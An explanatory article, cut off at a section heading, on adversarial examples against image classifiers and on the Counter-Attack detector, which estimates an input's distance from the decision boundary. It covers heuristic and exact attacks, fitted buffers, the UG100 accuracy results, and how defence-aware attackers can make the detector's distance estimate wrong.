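# Defence-aware attacks on detectors that estimate distance, and whether defenders hold an information advantage

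## What are adversarial examples, detectors and defence-aware attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, bounded amount so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier is any rule that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that changes too slight to notice could make an image network label pictures "ostrich" when it had labelled the originals correctly. Theoretical work on the phenomenon continues, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

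One response is to leave the classifier as it is and add a detector, a rule that accepts an input or flags it as suspect. Attackers can respond with a defence-aware attack, which is designed using knowledge of the defence (much of the literature calls this an "adaptive attack"). Researchers dispute whether the defender can keep any advantage against such attacks. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) argue that fooling their detector, Counter-Attack, is a harder computational problem than running it. Counter-Attack works by running its own attack on each incoming input. Their argument depends on a few definitions, most of them geometric.

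### Norms, radii and the decision boundary

The classifier receives a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A norm measures the size of a change to that list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms researchers use most. L0 is the number of pixels changed, L2 is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker shifts one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the change measures 2 in L0, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞.

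The radius, written ε, is the largest change a defence is meant to withstand, measured in a stated norm. An L∞ radius of 0.1 lets an attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. The radius is an imperfect proxy for whether a change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure captures human perception of similarity.

Some authors count a classifier's answer as wrong if it differs from the true label, while others, including Marro and Lombardi, count it as wrong if it differs from the classifier's answer to the unchanged input. A deployed detector has no access to true labels, so the quantities relevant to it all use the second definition. The decision boundary distance of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. A classifier is locally robust at an input if no input within ε of it receives a different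 answer, or equivalently if the decision boundary distance exceeds ε. Local robustness does not imply correctness. For example, a classifier that answers "ostrich" for a picture of a panda and for every picture within ε of it is locally robust at that picture but wrong on all of them.

### A distance worked out by hand

For a linear rule, we can calculate the distance to the boundary by hand. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, a and b, and the classifier computes the score 3a + 4b − 5, answering "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. At the point (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so the answer is "yes". The boundary is the line where the score is zero.

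The score falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4), directly opposite the weight vector. Each unit of Euclidean distance in that direction lowers the score by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The decision boundary distance is therefore 20/5 = 4, the length of the move that takes the score from 20 to 0. This move subtracts 2.4 from a and 3.2 from b and ends at (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

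*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the general formula for the distance, which is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, along with versions for other norms. Under L∞, the divisor becomes 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance shrinks to 20/7, about 2.86, because the attacker can now move both numbers by the full amount without increasing the L∞ distance. Since the distance depends on the norm, it can't be interpreted unless the norm is stated.

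### Why deep networks have no such formula

Many image networks consist of layers of units called ReLUs, each of which outputs its input if that input is positive and zero if it is not. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear rule like the one above, with its own weights. A small change to the input can switch some units and so change the weights. The nearest point with a different answer may lie under any of these patterns. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that, in the worst case, a solver may have to check 2ⁿ linear sub-problems for a network with n ReLUs, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300.

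Good solvers rule out most patterns without checking each one. But *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one such solver, also showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Roughly, this means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every case as the networks grow, and few computer scientists expect to find one. Marro and Lombardi proved that the attacker's problem, deciding whether any input within the radius receives a different answer, is also NP-complete.

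An exact attack is a search guaranteed to find the nearest input with a different answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) treated the on-off choices as whole-number variables in an optimisation problem and handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, it found an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 0.1 for 4.38% of the samples and proved that none existed for the rest. Exact attacks are significantly slower than attacks that follow gradients, according to *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), whose guarantees cover only small networks.

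Most researchers therefore use heuristic attacks, which are faster but carry no guarantee. A successful attack finds an input that gets a different answer, so the boundary is at most as far away as that input and may be much closer. If the attack finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist.

The excess can be large. DeepFool is a heuristic that repeats the pencil calculation. It replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and starts again from there until the network's answer changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with two older attacks on the same MNIST network. The average change, as a fraction of the image's own L2 length, was 0.20 with DeepFool, 0.25 with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and 1.0 with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. Since 0.20 is itself an upper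 limit on the smallest average change needed, the one-step figure was too large by a factor of at least about five.

### Two searches that follow the gradient

A gradient shows, for each number in the input, how much a small increase in that number would raise or lower a chosen quantity. Attackers usually choose a loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer, and then change the input in a direction that raises it.

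Projected gradient descent does this within a fixed radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general test of robustness. Under L∞ each round has two steps:

1. Shift every pixel by a small fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
2. If any pixel has now moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to that limit (the "projection").

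The next point is Proj(x + α · sign(∇L)), where x is the current point, α is the step size, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and Proj pulls the result back into the allowed region.

Applied to the linear rule, the search starts at (3, 4) with α = 1, a radius of 3 and a loss that rises as the score falls. It moves to (2, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 1), where the scores are 13, 6 and −1. The answer flips at an L∞ distance of 3, slightly more than the true minimum of 2.86, because the steps are coarse. With a radius of 2, the search would get no further than (1, 2), where the score is 6. This is the correct result, since no input within that radius receives a different answer.

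On a deep network the slope changes from place to place, and the loss has many separate peaks. A search that climbs one peak can miss a higher one, so attackers restart from random points inside the radius. Mądry and colleagues restarted 100,000 times for each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that some isolated, much higher peak could exist. Their result is good evidence that the search is hard to beat with similar methods, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that an exact attack does.

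Projected gradient descent answers a yes-or-no question about one radius. The Carlini-Wagner search instead looks for the smallest change that works, and so yields an estimate of the distance itself. It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where δ is the change, ‖δ‖ its size, and f a penalty that drops to zero or below exactly when the network gives the answer that the attacker wants. In the version that Carlini and Wagner settled on, f is the gap between the highest score among the other labels and the score of the wanted label.

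The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays so close to the original image that the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search overshoots the boundary and ends up farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner chose c with 20 rounds of binary search, running 10,000 gradient steps in each round when they compared designs. They also started from several random points near the original to lower the risk of getting stuck in a poor local minimum. Even with this tuning, the best of the seven penalties they tried gave changes about three times smaller than the worst. Another parameter, κ, sets the margin by which the wrong label must lead before the search stops. At κ = 0, the result lies just across the boundary.

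The method is slower than a one-step attack, but researchers still use it as a benchmark, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as often the stronger one for testing defences.

### What a detector adds

A detector classifies an input as adversarial or ordinary and does not change the label that the classifier assigns. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. A detector that flags 900 of 1,000 adversarial examples and 50 of 1,000 ordinary inputs has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

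Even at those rates, if only 10 of every 10,000 incoming images are adversarial, the detector will flag about 9 of them along with about 500 ordinary images. Most detectors compute a number and flag the input when that number passes a threshold, so the defender can trade one rate against the other by moving the threshold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that anyone who proposes such a detector plot the whole trade-off as a ROC curve.

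Another weakness of the true positive rate is that it depends on who made the adversarial examples. With a detector in place, an attacker needs an input that gets the wrong label and is also acceptable to the detector. An attack that ignores the detector aims only for the wrong label, so it evades the detector only by luck. An attack that targets the detector includes the detector's output in the loss, so each gradient step pushes towards both goals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which evaded all ten detectors it examined, calls these two kinds of attacker "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge". A detector can score very well against a zero-knowledge attacker and fail completely against a perfect-knowledge one. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that doesn't show how the defence will fare against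 later attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender then patches the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and someone has to design a new one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had already tested with attacks they considered adaptive. They reported that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

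### How much the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, which here means the model's structure, its weights and the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the network's structure but not its weights.

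NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box, but how much access an attacker has doesn't determine whether the attack takes the detector into account. An attacker with all the model's weights may still ignore the detector. Someone with only query access may know what type of detector is in use, and can then train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and hope they transfer to the real target, as they often do.

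Tests of defences usually assume white-box access because of Kerckhoffs's principle, published in 1883, that a security system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its design. Modern cryptography follows this principle by making the algorithm public and keeping only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers. They allow a defender a small secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a single fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

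A defence is supposed to hold against every attack within its stated radius, and no list of failed attacks can prove that it does, least of all attacks tuned to other defences. Testing against the best-informed attacker is the closest substitute for proof. A defence that survives this test should also survive weaker attackers, but surviving weaker attackers doesn't show that it would survive the best-informed one. The results are somewhat pessimistic. NIST describes black-box attacks as the most practical, and a detector that falls to a white-box attack may still be hard to beat for an attacker who can only send queries.

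## How does a detector estimate an input's distance from the decision boundary?

The smallest change that fools a classifier leaves the input just across the decision boundary, so an input that lies close to the boundary is suspect. Counter-Attack finds such inputs by attacking each one itself. Marro (2022), in *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings*, a thesis at the University of Bologna, sets out the procedure:

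1. Run an untargeted attack on the incoming input x. "Untargeted" means that any change of answer counts as a success, whatever the new answer is.
2. Measure the distance h between x and the input that the attack found.
3. Subtract a buffer b, which corrects for the amount by which h probably exceeds the true distance.
4. Flag x if h − b ≤ ε, and accept it otherwise.

Depending on the application, the system can reject a flagged input, ask the sender for more information, or pass the input to a person or a slower, more robust model to classify.

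Suppose the classifier uses the linear rule 3a + 4b − 5 and the radius is 1 in L2. The original input is (0.9, 1.2), where the score is 2.5 and the answer is "yes". An attacker moves it by 0.8 straight towards the boundary, to (0.42, 0.56), where the score is −1.5 and the answer is "no". The detector receives only the second point. It attacks that point, finds that the answer flips back after a move of 1.5/5 = 0.3, and flags the point because 0.3 is less than 1.

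The exact version of the detector needs only the classifier and an attack. It has no model of what adversarial examples look like. Several earlier defences also attacked each input, but then checked for a trait their designers expected adversarial examples to have, such as needing unusually many attack steps. An attacker can often produce examples without that trait.

### Why the exact version catches every change within the radius

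With an exact attack and a buffer of zero, h equals the input's distance from the decision boundary. Then no change of size ε or less can both alter the classifier's answer and get past the detector. Marro and Lombardi's proof relies on distance being the same in both directions.

Suppose an attacker starts from x and wants an input x' within ε of it that the classifier classifies differently. If no such x' exists, the attack fails whatever the detector does. If one does exist, then x is a differently classified input within ε of x', because ‖x − x'‖ = ‖x' − x‖. When the detector runs the exact attack on x', it therefore finds either x or a closer input that is also classified differently from x'. The distance h is at most ε in both cases, so the detector flags x'.

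In effect, the detector searches for possible originals without having to identify the one the attacker started from. The proof makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so the guarantee holds even when the attacker has white-box access.

The theorem as Marro and Lombardi printed it covers attacks "with radius greater than or equal to ε", but it should say "less than or equal to". Their proof deals with changes of at most ε, and they note in the same paper that the attacker's problem has no solution when the attacker's radius is no larger than the detector's. The linear rule gives a counterexample to the printed version. With ε still at 1, an attacker who starts at (3, 4) and moves 5.5 straight towards the boundary reaches (−0.3, −0.4). The score there is −7.5, so the answer has changed to "no", but the detector accepts the input because it is now 1.5 from the boundary. Separately,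 Marro and Lombardi prove that, for networks in general, finding such larger changes is computationally hard in the worst case.

The guarantee carries over to other norms, sometimes with a smaller radius. The L2 size of a change is never less than its L∞ size, so a detector that uses L∞ with a radius of 0.1 also catches every change of up to 0.1 in L2. A detector that uses L2 with radius ε catches L∞ changes only up to ε/√n, where n is the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L2 radius of 1.4 protects against L∞ changes of up to 1.4/√784 = 0.05.

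The guarantee doesn't make the classifier's answers correct, since local robustness never does.

### Searches that overestimate and searches that underestimate

Exact attacks are too slow for all but small networks, so a practical detector has to estimate the distance. The kind of mistake it can make depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low.

A heuristic attack never underestimates an input's distance from the decision boundary, so every input the detector flags does have a differently classified input within ε. But the attack can miss such an input. If ε is 0.10, the true distance is 0.09 and the estimate is 0.11, the detector accepts an input it should have flagged. The symmetry argument therefore fails at its last step, because the original input lies within ε but the heuristic may not find it.

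A lower bound has the opposite effect. A solver that stops before finding the nearest differently classified input can often still prove that none exists within some smaller distance. If that distance exceeds ε, the classifier is locally robust at x. If it doesn't, the classifier may still be robust there. With a radius of 0.10, a true distance of 0.12 and a lower bound of 0.08, the detector raises a false alarm. But a lower bound never exceeds the true distance, so the detector still flags every x' in the proof above. A defender who uses lower bounds therefore keeps the full guarantee against changes of up to ε but gets more false alarms.

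Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the heuristic attack with a lower bound on the distance. A detector could run the attack first and flag the input if the attack succeeds. If it fails, the detector could compute the lower bound and accept the input if the bound exceeds ε. The exact solver or a human reviewer would then only need to handle the inputs that neither test settles.

A heuristic would be just as safe as a lower bound if its error had a known limit. Write d for the true decision boundary distance, and suppose that a search always returns a value h with

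d ≤ h ≤ α · d

for some known factor α. Dividing by α gives h/α ≤ d, so h/α is a lower bound on the true distance. If h/α exceeds ε, then d does too, and accepting the input is safe. In the terms of the four steps, the buffer is h − h/α. With α = 1.1 and a radius of 0.10, the detector flags every input for which h is at most 0.11. The false alarms are also limited. Since d never exceeds h, they can only affect inputs whose true distance lies between 0.10 and 0.11.

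The common heuristics have no such factor. DeepFool, for instance, stops as soon as the answer changes, and Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that nothing bounds the gap between DeepFool's result and the smallest possible change. Marro describes developing attacks with such a factor as a promising direction for research.

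Brau and colleagues estimate the distance by searching along a straight line. For a classifier with two answers, the line starts at the input and follows the direction in which the score moves fastest towards zero, and a root-finding algorithm locates the point where the score reaches zero. For more than two answers, one version of the method repeats the search for each rival label and keeps the shortest distance. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier, because the line meets the boundary at its nearest point. A deep network's boundary curves, so the line may meet it farther away than the nearest point, but the difference shrinks as the input gets closer to the boundary. Brau and colleagues prove a limit on the error for inputs within some distance σ of the boundary, where σ depends on the classifier's first and second derivatives.

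This is useful for a detector because it has to judge inputs near the boundary most accurately. But in practice Brau and colleagues estimate σ from experiments, so any guarantee computed this way is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Fitting a buffer to measured errors

Even without a guaranteed factor, a designer can measure how far a heuristic overshoots on sample inputs and correct for it, so a weak attack can work well in a detector if its error is predictable. Marro and Lombardi observe that an attack that always overshot by exactly 10% would be as good as an exact attack, since dividing its result by 1.1 would recover the true distance.

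Marro describes three ways to fit the buffer. Each needs sample inputs whose true distances have been computed beforehand with an exact solver. In each case, the corrected distance can be a straight-line function of the heuristic distance, h − b = m · h + k, where the designer fits m and k to the samples.

Least-squares fitting chooses m and k to minimise the average squared difference between the corrected distance and the true one. It is easy to do and to understand, but squaring gives outliers a lot of weight. A few inputs whose distance the heuristic badly overestimated can pull the whole line down, so the corrected distances of other inputs come out too low and the detector flags some of them needlessly.

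Quantile regression fits the line so that a chosen share of the true distances fall below it, which lets the designer control how often the correction errs in each direction. At a quantile of 1%, the corrected distance is too high for only about 1% of the samples, so the detector rarely misses an input but raises more false alarms. At 99%, it raises few false alarms but misses more inputs. At 50%, the line follows the median, which outliers barely affect.

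The chance-constrained model minimises the squared error among buffers that satisfy a condition on probability. For example, the designer can limit false alarms by requiring the corrected distance to be at least the true distance for 95% of inputs. Requiring it to be at most the true distance limits misses instead. Marro's printed formula adds the buffer b to h inside the squared error, but the detector subtracts it, so the version that matches the detector minimises the average of (h − b − d)².

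These buffers describe how the heuristic behaves on typical inputs, so they guarantee nothing about any single input. An attacker can look for an unusual input on which the estimate is much too high. Marro acknowledges that fitting a buffer to sampled data can violate his own guideline that a defence should use no information from outside the model. He suggests multiplying the buffer by a fixed factor to allow for mistaken assumptions, and warns that a more complicated buffer, such as a neural network, may introduce flaws that an attacker can exploit.

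### How accurate are heuristic estimates?

Marro and Lombardi tested how predictable the errors are by comparing heuristic distances with exact ones, and released the results as a dataset called UG100. They used about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset, they trained three network designs in three ways, giving nine networks. The first way was standard training. The second was adversarial training, in which the network learns from examples altered by projected gradient descent. The third added pruning and an extra loss term to adversarial training, to make the network easier for a solver to analyse.

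The networks had to be small so that the solver could compute exact distances. They had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and five of the six designs had a single hidden layer. Finding designs that were reasonably accurate and that the solver could handle still took about four months of manual search. With standard training, the networks classified 90–96% of MNIST images correctly but only 48–56% of CIFAR10 images.

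Marro and Lombardi ran seven heuristics on each image and measured distances in L∞. Six were published attacks, including DeepFool, projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner search, and the seventh added random noise. They kept the nearest differently classified input that any heuristic found. Heuristics never underestimate the distance to the boundary, so the smallest estimate is the most accurate. They then computed the true distance with MIPVerify, the exact attack from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

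They ran the heuristics with two groups of settings, a slow "strong" one and a faster "balanced" one:

| Dataset and settings | Mean excess over the true distance | Images with an error below 1/255 | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong | 4.09% | 79.81% | 0.992 |
| MNIST, balanced | 4.65% | 77.78% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR10, strong | 2.21% | 98.40% | 0.997 |
| CIFAR10, balanced | 2.04% | 98.74% | 0.998 |

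The value 1/255 is the smallest step in pixel brightness in an 8-bit image. R² measures how well a linear function of the heuristic distance predicts the true distance, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. Values this close to 1 support the use of a simple linear buffer. The faster settings were almost as good as the slow ones on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR10, so Marro and Lombardi conjecture that more computation does not necessarily make the estimates more predictable.

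The error varied considerably between networks. With the strong settings, the mean excess across the MNIST networks was 3.14% after standard training and 5.19% after adversarial training. For CIFAR10, the figures were 1.72% and 3.56%. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the mean excess was 8.76%, and fewer than half of the errors were below 1/255. The larger errors after adversarial training are a drawback for Counter-Attack, since a defender would probably want to use it on a network that already has some robustness from training.

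Pooling the attacks made the estimates much more accurate. On MNIST with the strong settings, projected gradient descent, the best single attack by R², overestimated the distance by 10.98%, compared with 4.09% for the full pool. The Brendel and Bethge attack overestimated it by 18.50% on its own, but removing that attack raised the pool's overestimate to 6.76%, apparently because it does well on images where the others do badly. Removing both the random noise and the one-step fast gradient sign method made practically no difference.

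Marro and Lombardi also tested the quantile buffers, fitting each on four fifths of the images and checking it on the rest. The 50% buffers behaved almost exactly as intended, but the 99% buffers were less reliable. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, only 89.84% of the true distances fell below the line, so about 10% of the corrected distances were too low instead of the intended 1%. Corrected distances that are too low produce false alarms, while those that are too high can lead to misses, so the 1% buffers matter more for security. They mostly came within a few tenths of a percentage point of the target, but on one CIFAR10 network an average of 4.14% of the corrected distances were too high, about four times the intended rate. Marro found that the median buffer best balanced the two kinds of error at most radii, though a defender who fears misses more than false alarms has reason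 to choose a lower quantile.

The main limitation of these results is that the comparison used only unaltered test images. The high R² values show that the heuristics estimate distances well for ordinary inputs, but not that the estimates stay accurate for inputs designed to mislead the heuristics.

The comparison also leaves out images for which the solver did not finish. MIPVerify's main runs were limited to two hours each, and Marro and Lombardi dropped every case in which it could not prove that its answer was optimal. On average, this removed 11.95% of the MNIST images and 16.30% of the CIFAR10 images. On one CIFAR10 network with standard training, the solver finished on only 56.32% of the images. Marro's thesis gives identical figures for mean excess but much lower shares of excluded images, 4.38% and 1.56%, and it is unclear how both sets of exclusion figures can be right. If the images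 that are hard for the solver are also hard for the heuristics, the true excess is larger than the figures in the table.

Finally, the networks were tiny by current standards, and repeating the comparison on a large network would require a much faster exact method. The solver and the strong heuristics together used about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, including test runs, or roughly one core-hour for each pairing of an image with a network. The balanced heuristics took about eight hours on one desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, or less than a second per pairing.

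### Genuine inputs near the boundary

When Marro and Lombardi write that heuristic Counter-Attack has no false positives, they mean that every input it flags lacks local robustness. Flagged inputs aren't necessarily adversarial examples, because an unaltered image can also lie within ε of the boundary, and the detector will flag it. In the linear example at the start of this section, the original input (0.9, 1.2) is 0.5 from the boundary, so a detector with a radius of 1 flags it even though no attacker has altered it.

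The exact version of the detector flags a genuine input if its distance from the decision boundary is at most ε. The share of genuine inputs flagged ranges from 0%, for a classifier that is locally robust at all of them, to 100%, for one that is robust at none. The MNIST classifier described earlier had adversarial examples within an L∞ distance of 0.1 for 4.38% of samples, so the detector would flag around 4% of genuine inputs at that radius. This might be acceptable if a person can review the flagged images.

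The results are much less encouraging for the UG100 networks trained on CIFAR10. For one network with standard training, all the true distances that Marro and Lombardi plotted are below 0.03. At a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), which they describe as a common choice, exact Counter-Attack would flag every plotted image and be useless as a filter. Adversarial training of the same design extends the range of distances to about 0.05 but lowers accuracy from 55.81% to 51.35%. The version with pruning extends the range to about 0.14 but lowers accuracy to 37.33%.

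A defender can reduce the number of flags by choosing a smaller radius, but the guarantee then no longer covers changes between the new radius and the old one. Subtracting a buffer increases the number of flags because it brings more inputs below the threshold. Marro and Lombardi therefore present Counter-Attack as a complement to robust training. A more robust classifier has fewer genuine inputs near its boundary, which leaves fewer for the detector to handle.

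The detector also has to attack the inputs it accepts. Classifying an image takes one pass through the network, whereas an iterative attack may take thousands. Marro and Lombardi tried limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 passes per image and found that DeepFool, though not the strongest attack in the pool, gave adequate results with very few passes.

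## How can an attacker make the distance estimate wrong?

To get past Counter-Attack, an attacker needs one input that meets three conditions at once. As Marro formulates the problem, the attacker starts from an original input x and looks for an x' such that

‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x') ∈ C(x), and h(x') − b(x') > ε

Here f(x') is the label the classifier gives x', C(x) is the set of labels the attacker would accept, h(x') is the distance that the detector's own search returns, and b(x') is the buffer. If the attacker would accept any change of label, C(x) contains every label except f(x).

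An attacker who stays within ε cannot succeed against an exact search with no buffer, because the search would find x itself or something nearer. So the attack works only if the detector's search misses an input that the attacker already has.

The size of the mistake the attacker needs depends on the original. Write d(x) and d(x') for the true decision boundary distances. The answer changes somewhere on the straight line from x to x', so in L2 or L∞ the two distances add up to at most ‖x' − x‖, which is at most ε. That makes d(x') at most ε − d(x). The detector accepts x' only if h(x') is more than ε + b(x'), so

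h(x') − d(x') > d(x) + b(x')

The attack works only if the estimate exceeds the true distance by more than the buffer plus the original's own distance from the boundary. If an original is only 0.005 from the boundary and the radius is 0.1, x' may be as far as 0.095 from the boundary. Without a buffer, a 6% overestimate is then enough, and this is close to the average errors that Marro and Lombardi measured on some of their adversarially trained networks. If the original is 0.08 from the boundary, x' is at most 0.02 away, and the search would have to return more than five times the true distance. An attacker cannot start from an original more than ε from the boundary. Robust training therefore makes the detector harder to fool, as well as reducing the number of genuine inputs that it flags.

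### Moving farther instead

An attacker can also leave the estimate alone and make a change larger than ε, aiming for a misclassified input that really is more than ε from the boundary. Even an exact detector will accept such an input. By the same straight-line argument, the change must be larger than ε + d(x).

Attackers have used this approach against certified classifiers, which supply a proof that every input within some distance of the given one gets the same answer. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) introduced the "Shadow Attack", which makes large but hard-to-notice changes that lead the classifier to give the wrong label with a strong certificate. The certificate is still valid, because the neighbouring inputs get the same wrong label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out more generally that adversarial examples can have certificates too, so a certificate can't distinguish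 altered inputs from clean ones. Its attack, which uses the certificates as a guide, produced the smallest changes 74% more often than comparable attacks.

A defender who promises protection only up to ε keeps that promise even if a larger change gets through. Marro and Lombardi's hardness proof concerns larger changes against an exact detector, but it doesn't establish how hard it is to exploit a heuristic detector's mistakes.

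### An example on a line

Suppose the input is a single number and the classifier computes the score

s(x) = min(11x − 6.6, 3 − x)

It answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. The score rises steeply, passes zero at 0.6, peaks at 0.8 and then falls gently until it reaches zero again at 3. So the answer is "yes" between 0.6 and 3 and "no" elsewhere. The original is at 0, so the right answer is "no", and the radius is 1.

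The attacker submits 0.9, where the score is 2.1 and the answer is "yes". The nearest boundary is at 0.6, so the true distance is 0.3. But the detector's search follows the slope, as DeepFool does. At 0.9 the score falls by 1 for each unit to the right, so the search divides 2.1 by 1, moves 2.1 to the right and arrives at 3. The answer changes there, so the search stops and returns 2.1. A 5% buffer reduces this to 1.995, which is still more than 1, so the detector accepts the input.

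An attacker unaware of the detector would look for the smallest change that works and stop just past 0.6. From there, the slope leads straight back to the nearer boundary, so the detector flags the input. A defence-aware attacker goes slightly farther, past the peak at 0.8, where the slope points away from the original. The detector doesn't flag any point between that peak and 1.

A larger buffer would cause false alarms. To flag the input at distance 0.9, the detector would have to subtract at least 1.1, or about 52%, from its estimate. If it subtracted that percentage from every estimate, it would also flag every correctly estimated input at a distance between 1 and 2.1, although all of these are outside the radius.

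A second search does much better if it begins by moving left, to 0.7. The score there is 1.1 and the slope is 11, so the next step moves 0.1 farther left, to the boundary at 0.6. This search returns a distance of 0.3, or 0.285 after the buffer, and the detector flags the input.

The attacker can also use the larger-change attack on this line. The points between 1.66 and 1.94 are at least 1.06 from both boundaries. This leaves more than 1 after the 5% buffer, so the detector would not flag them however good its search was. Without a buffer, the attacker would have to move more than 1.6, the radius plus the original's distance of 0.6. The buffer raises this to about 1.65.

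### How the detector's search goes wrong

The search in the example went wrong because the slope was misleading. On a deep network, the search can also stop at a local optimum, where every small move makes the loss worse even though an input with a different answer lies nearby. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) catalogues six ways gradient-based attacks fail, to help researchers who test defences. Counter-Attack defends by running the same kind of search, so most of these failures can affect it too.

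A system may have no useful gradient at all. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a system that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before passing it to the network. The output then changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A search that follows the gradient never moves from its starting point, even though the rounding barely affects accuracy and leaves the network about as easy to fool as before.

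Goodfellow targeted CLEVER, a method that estimates the distance without running an attack. It samples gradients at random points around the input to find how steep the score can be, because a steeper score could reach zero closer to the input. CLEVER's designers meant the result as a lower bound on the distance, but Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". With the rounding step, nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER treats the network as constant and rates it as extremely robust.

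*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that sampling many points helps the method escape regions where the gradient is uninformative, but accepted that layers without a gradient remained a concern. On the line, sampling between −0.1 and 1.9 would find both the slope of 11 and the gentler slope at 0.9. Dividing the score of 2.1 by 11 gives about 0.19, a valid lower bound on the true distance of 0.3. But if the classifier rounded its inputs, the slope would be zero at almost every sample.

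Some defenders add rounding or image compression to deprive attackers of a gradient. This is self-defeating for Counter-Attack, because the detector needs the gradient too. Marro therefore suggests training models that are easier to attack, to avoid unexpected overestimates of the distance.

A search can also stop too early if it takes too few steps or its steps are too short. Ten steps of 0.02 cover at most 0.2, so they cannot reach a boundary 0.3 away. Pintor and colleagues check for this by testing whether the loss is still improving noticeably over the last ten steps.

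Software errors can also make the estimate wrong. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of projected gradient descent in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the search, even when only an earlier point had changed the answer. If a detector used one of these versions, its search could cross the boundary and come back, and the detector could then accept the input.

If the search starts from a fixed point, an attacker with white-box access can work out its whole path in advance. Random restarts help, but how much depends on the input. If the detector on the line starts from a random point within 1 of 0.9, about 45% of the starting points either already have a different answer or lead to the boundary at 0.6, so ten restarts would all fail only about 0.25% of the time. But an attacker targeting a deep network can look for an input where far fewer starting points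 work. If only 1% work, ten restarts all fail about 90% of the time.

Pintor and colleagues provide a test for each of the six failures, and a detector could run most of them on its own search. These tests would catch missing gradients and searches that stop too early, but not the mistake in the line example. At 0.9 the gradient exists and is stable, and the search finishes properly and finds an input with a different answer. Its only fault is that it misses a nearer one. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing all the tests doesn't show that a stronger attack would fail.

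### Optimising against a search inside the detector

To find such inputs, the attacker runs an outer search over x', and the detector runs its inner search on each candidate. The attacker tries to raise h(x') − b(x') above ε while keeping x' within the radius and the answer wrong.

Combining these goals poorly in a single loss wastes much of the allowed change. Tramèr and colleagues give an example from a defence that has a separate detector for each label. Its designers tested it with an attack that first got a wrong label and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong labels. But only the detector for the label the classifier gives can reject the input. For each wrong label, Tramèr and colleagues instead got the classifier to give that label by a small margin and then raised only that label's detector score. At a false positive rate of 5%, this cut the defence's robust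 accuracy, the share of inputs it still handles correctly under attack, from 30% to 11%. Against Counter-Attack, the equivalent is to get just past the boundary and use the rest of the radius to raise the distance estimate.

#### Differentiating through the steps

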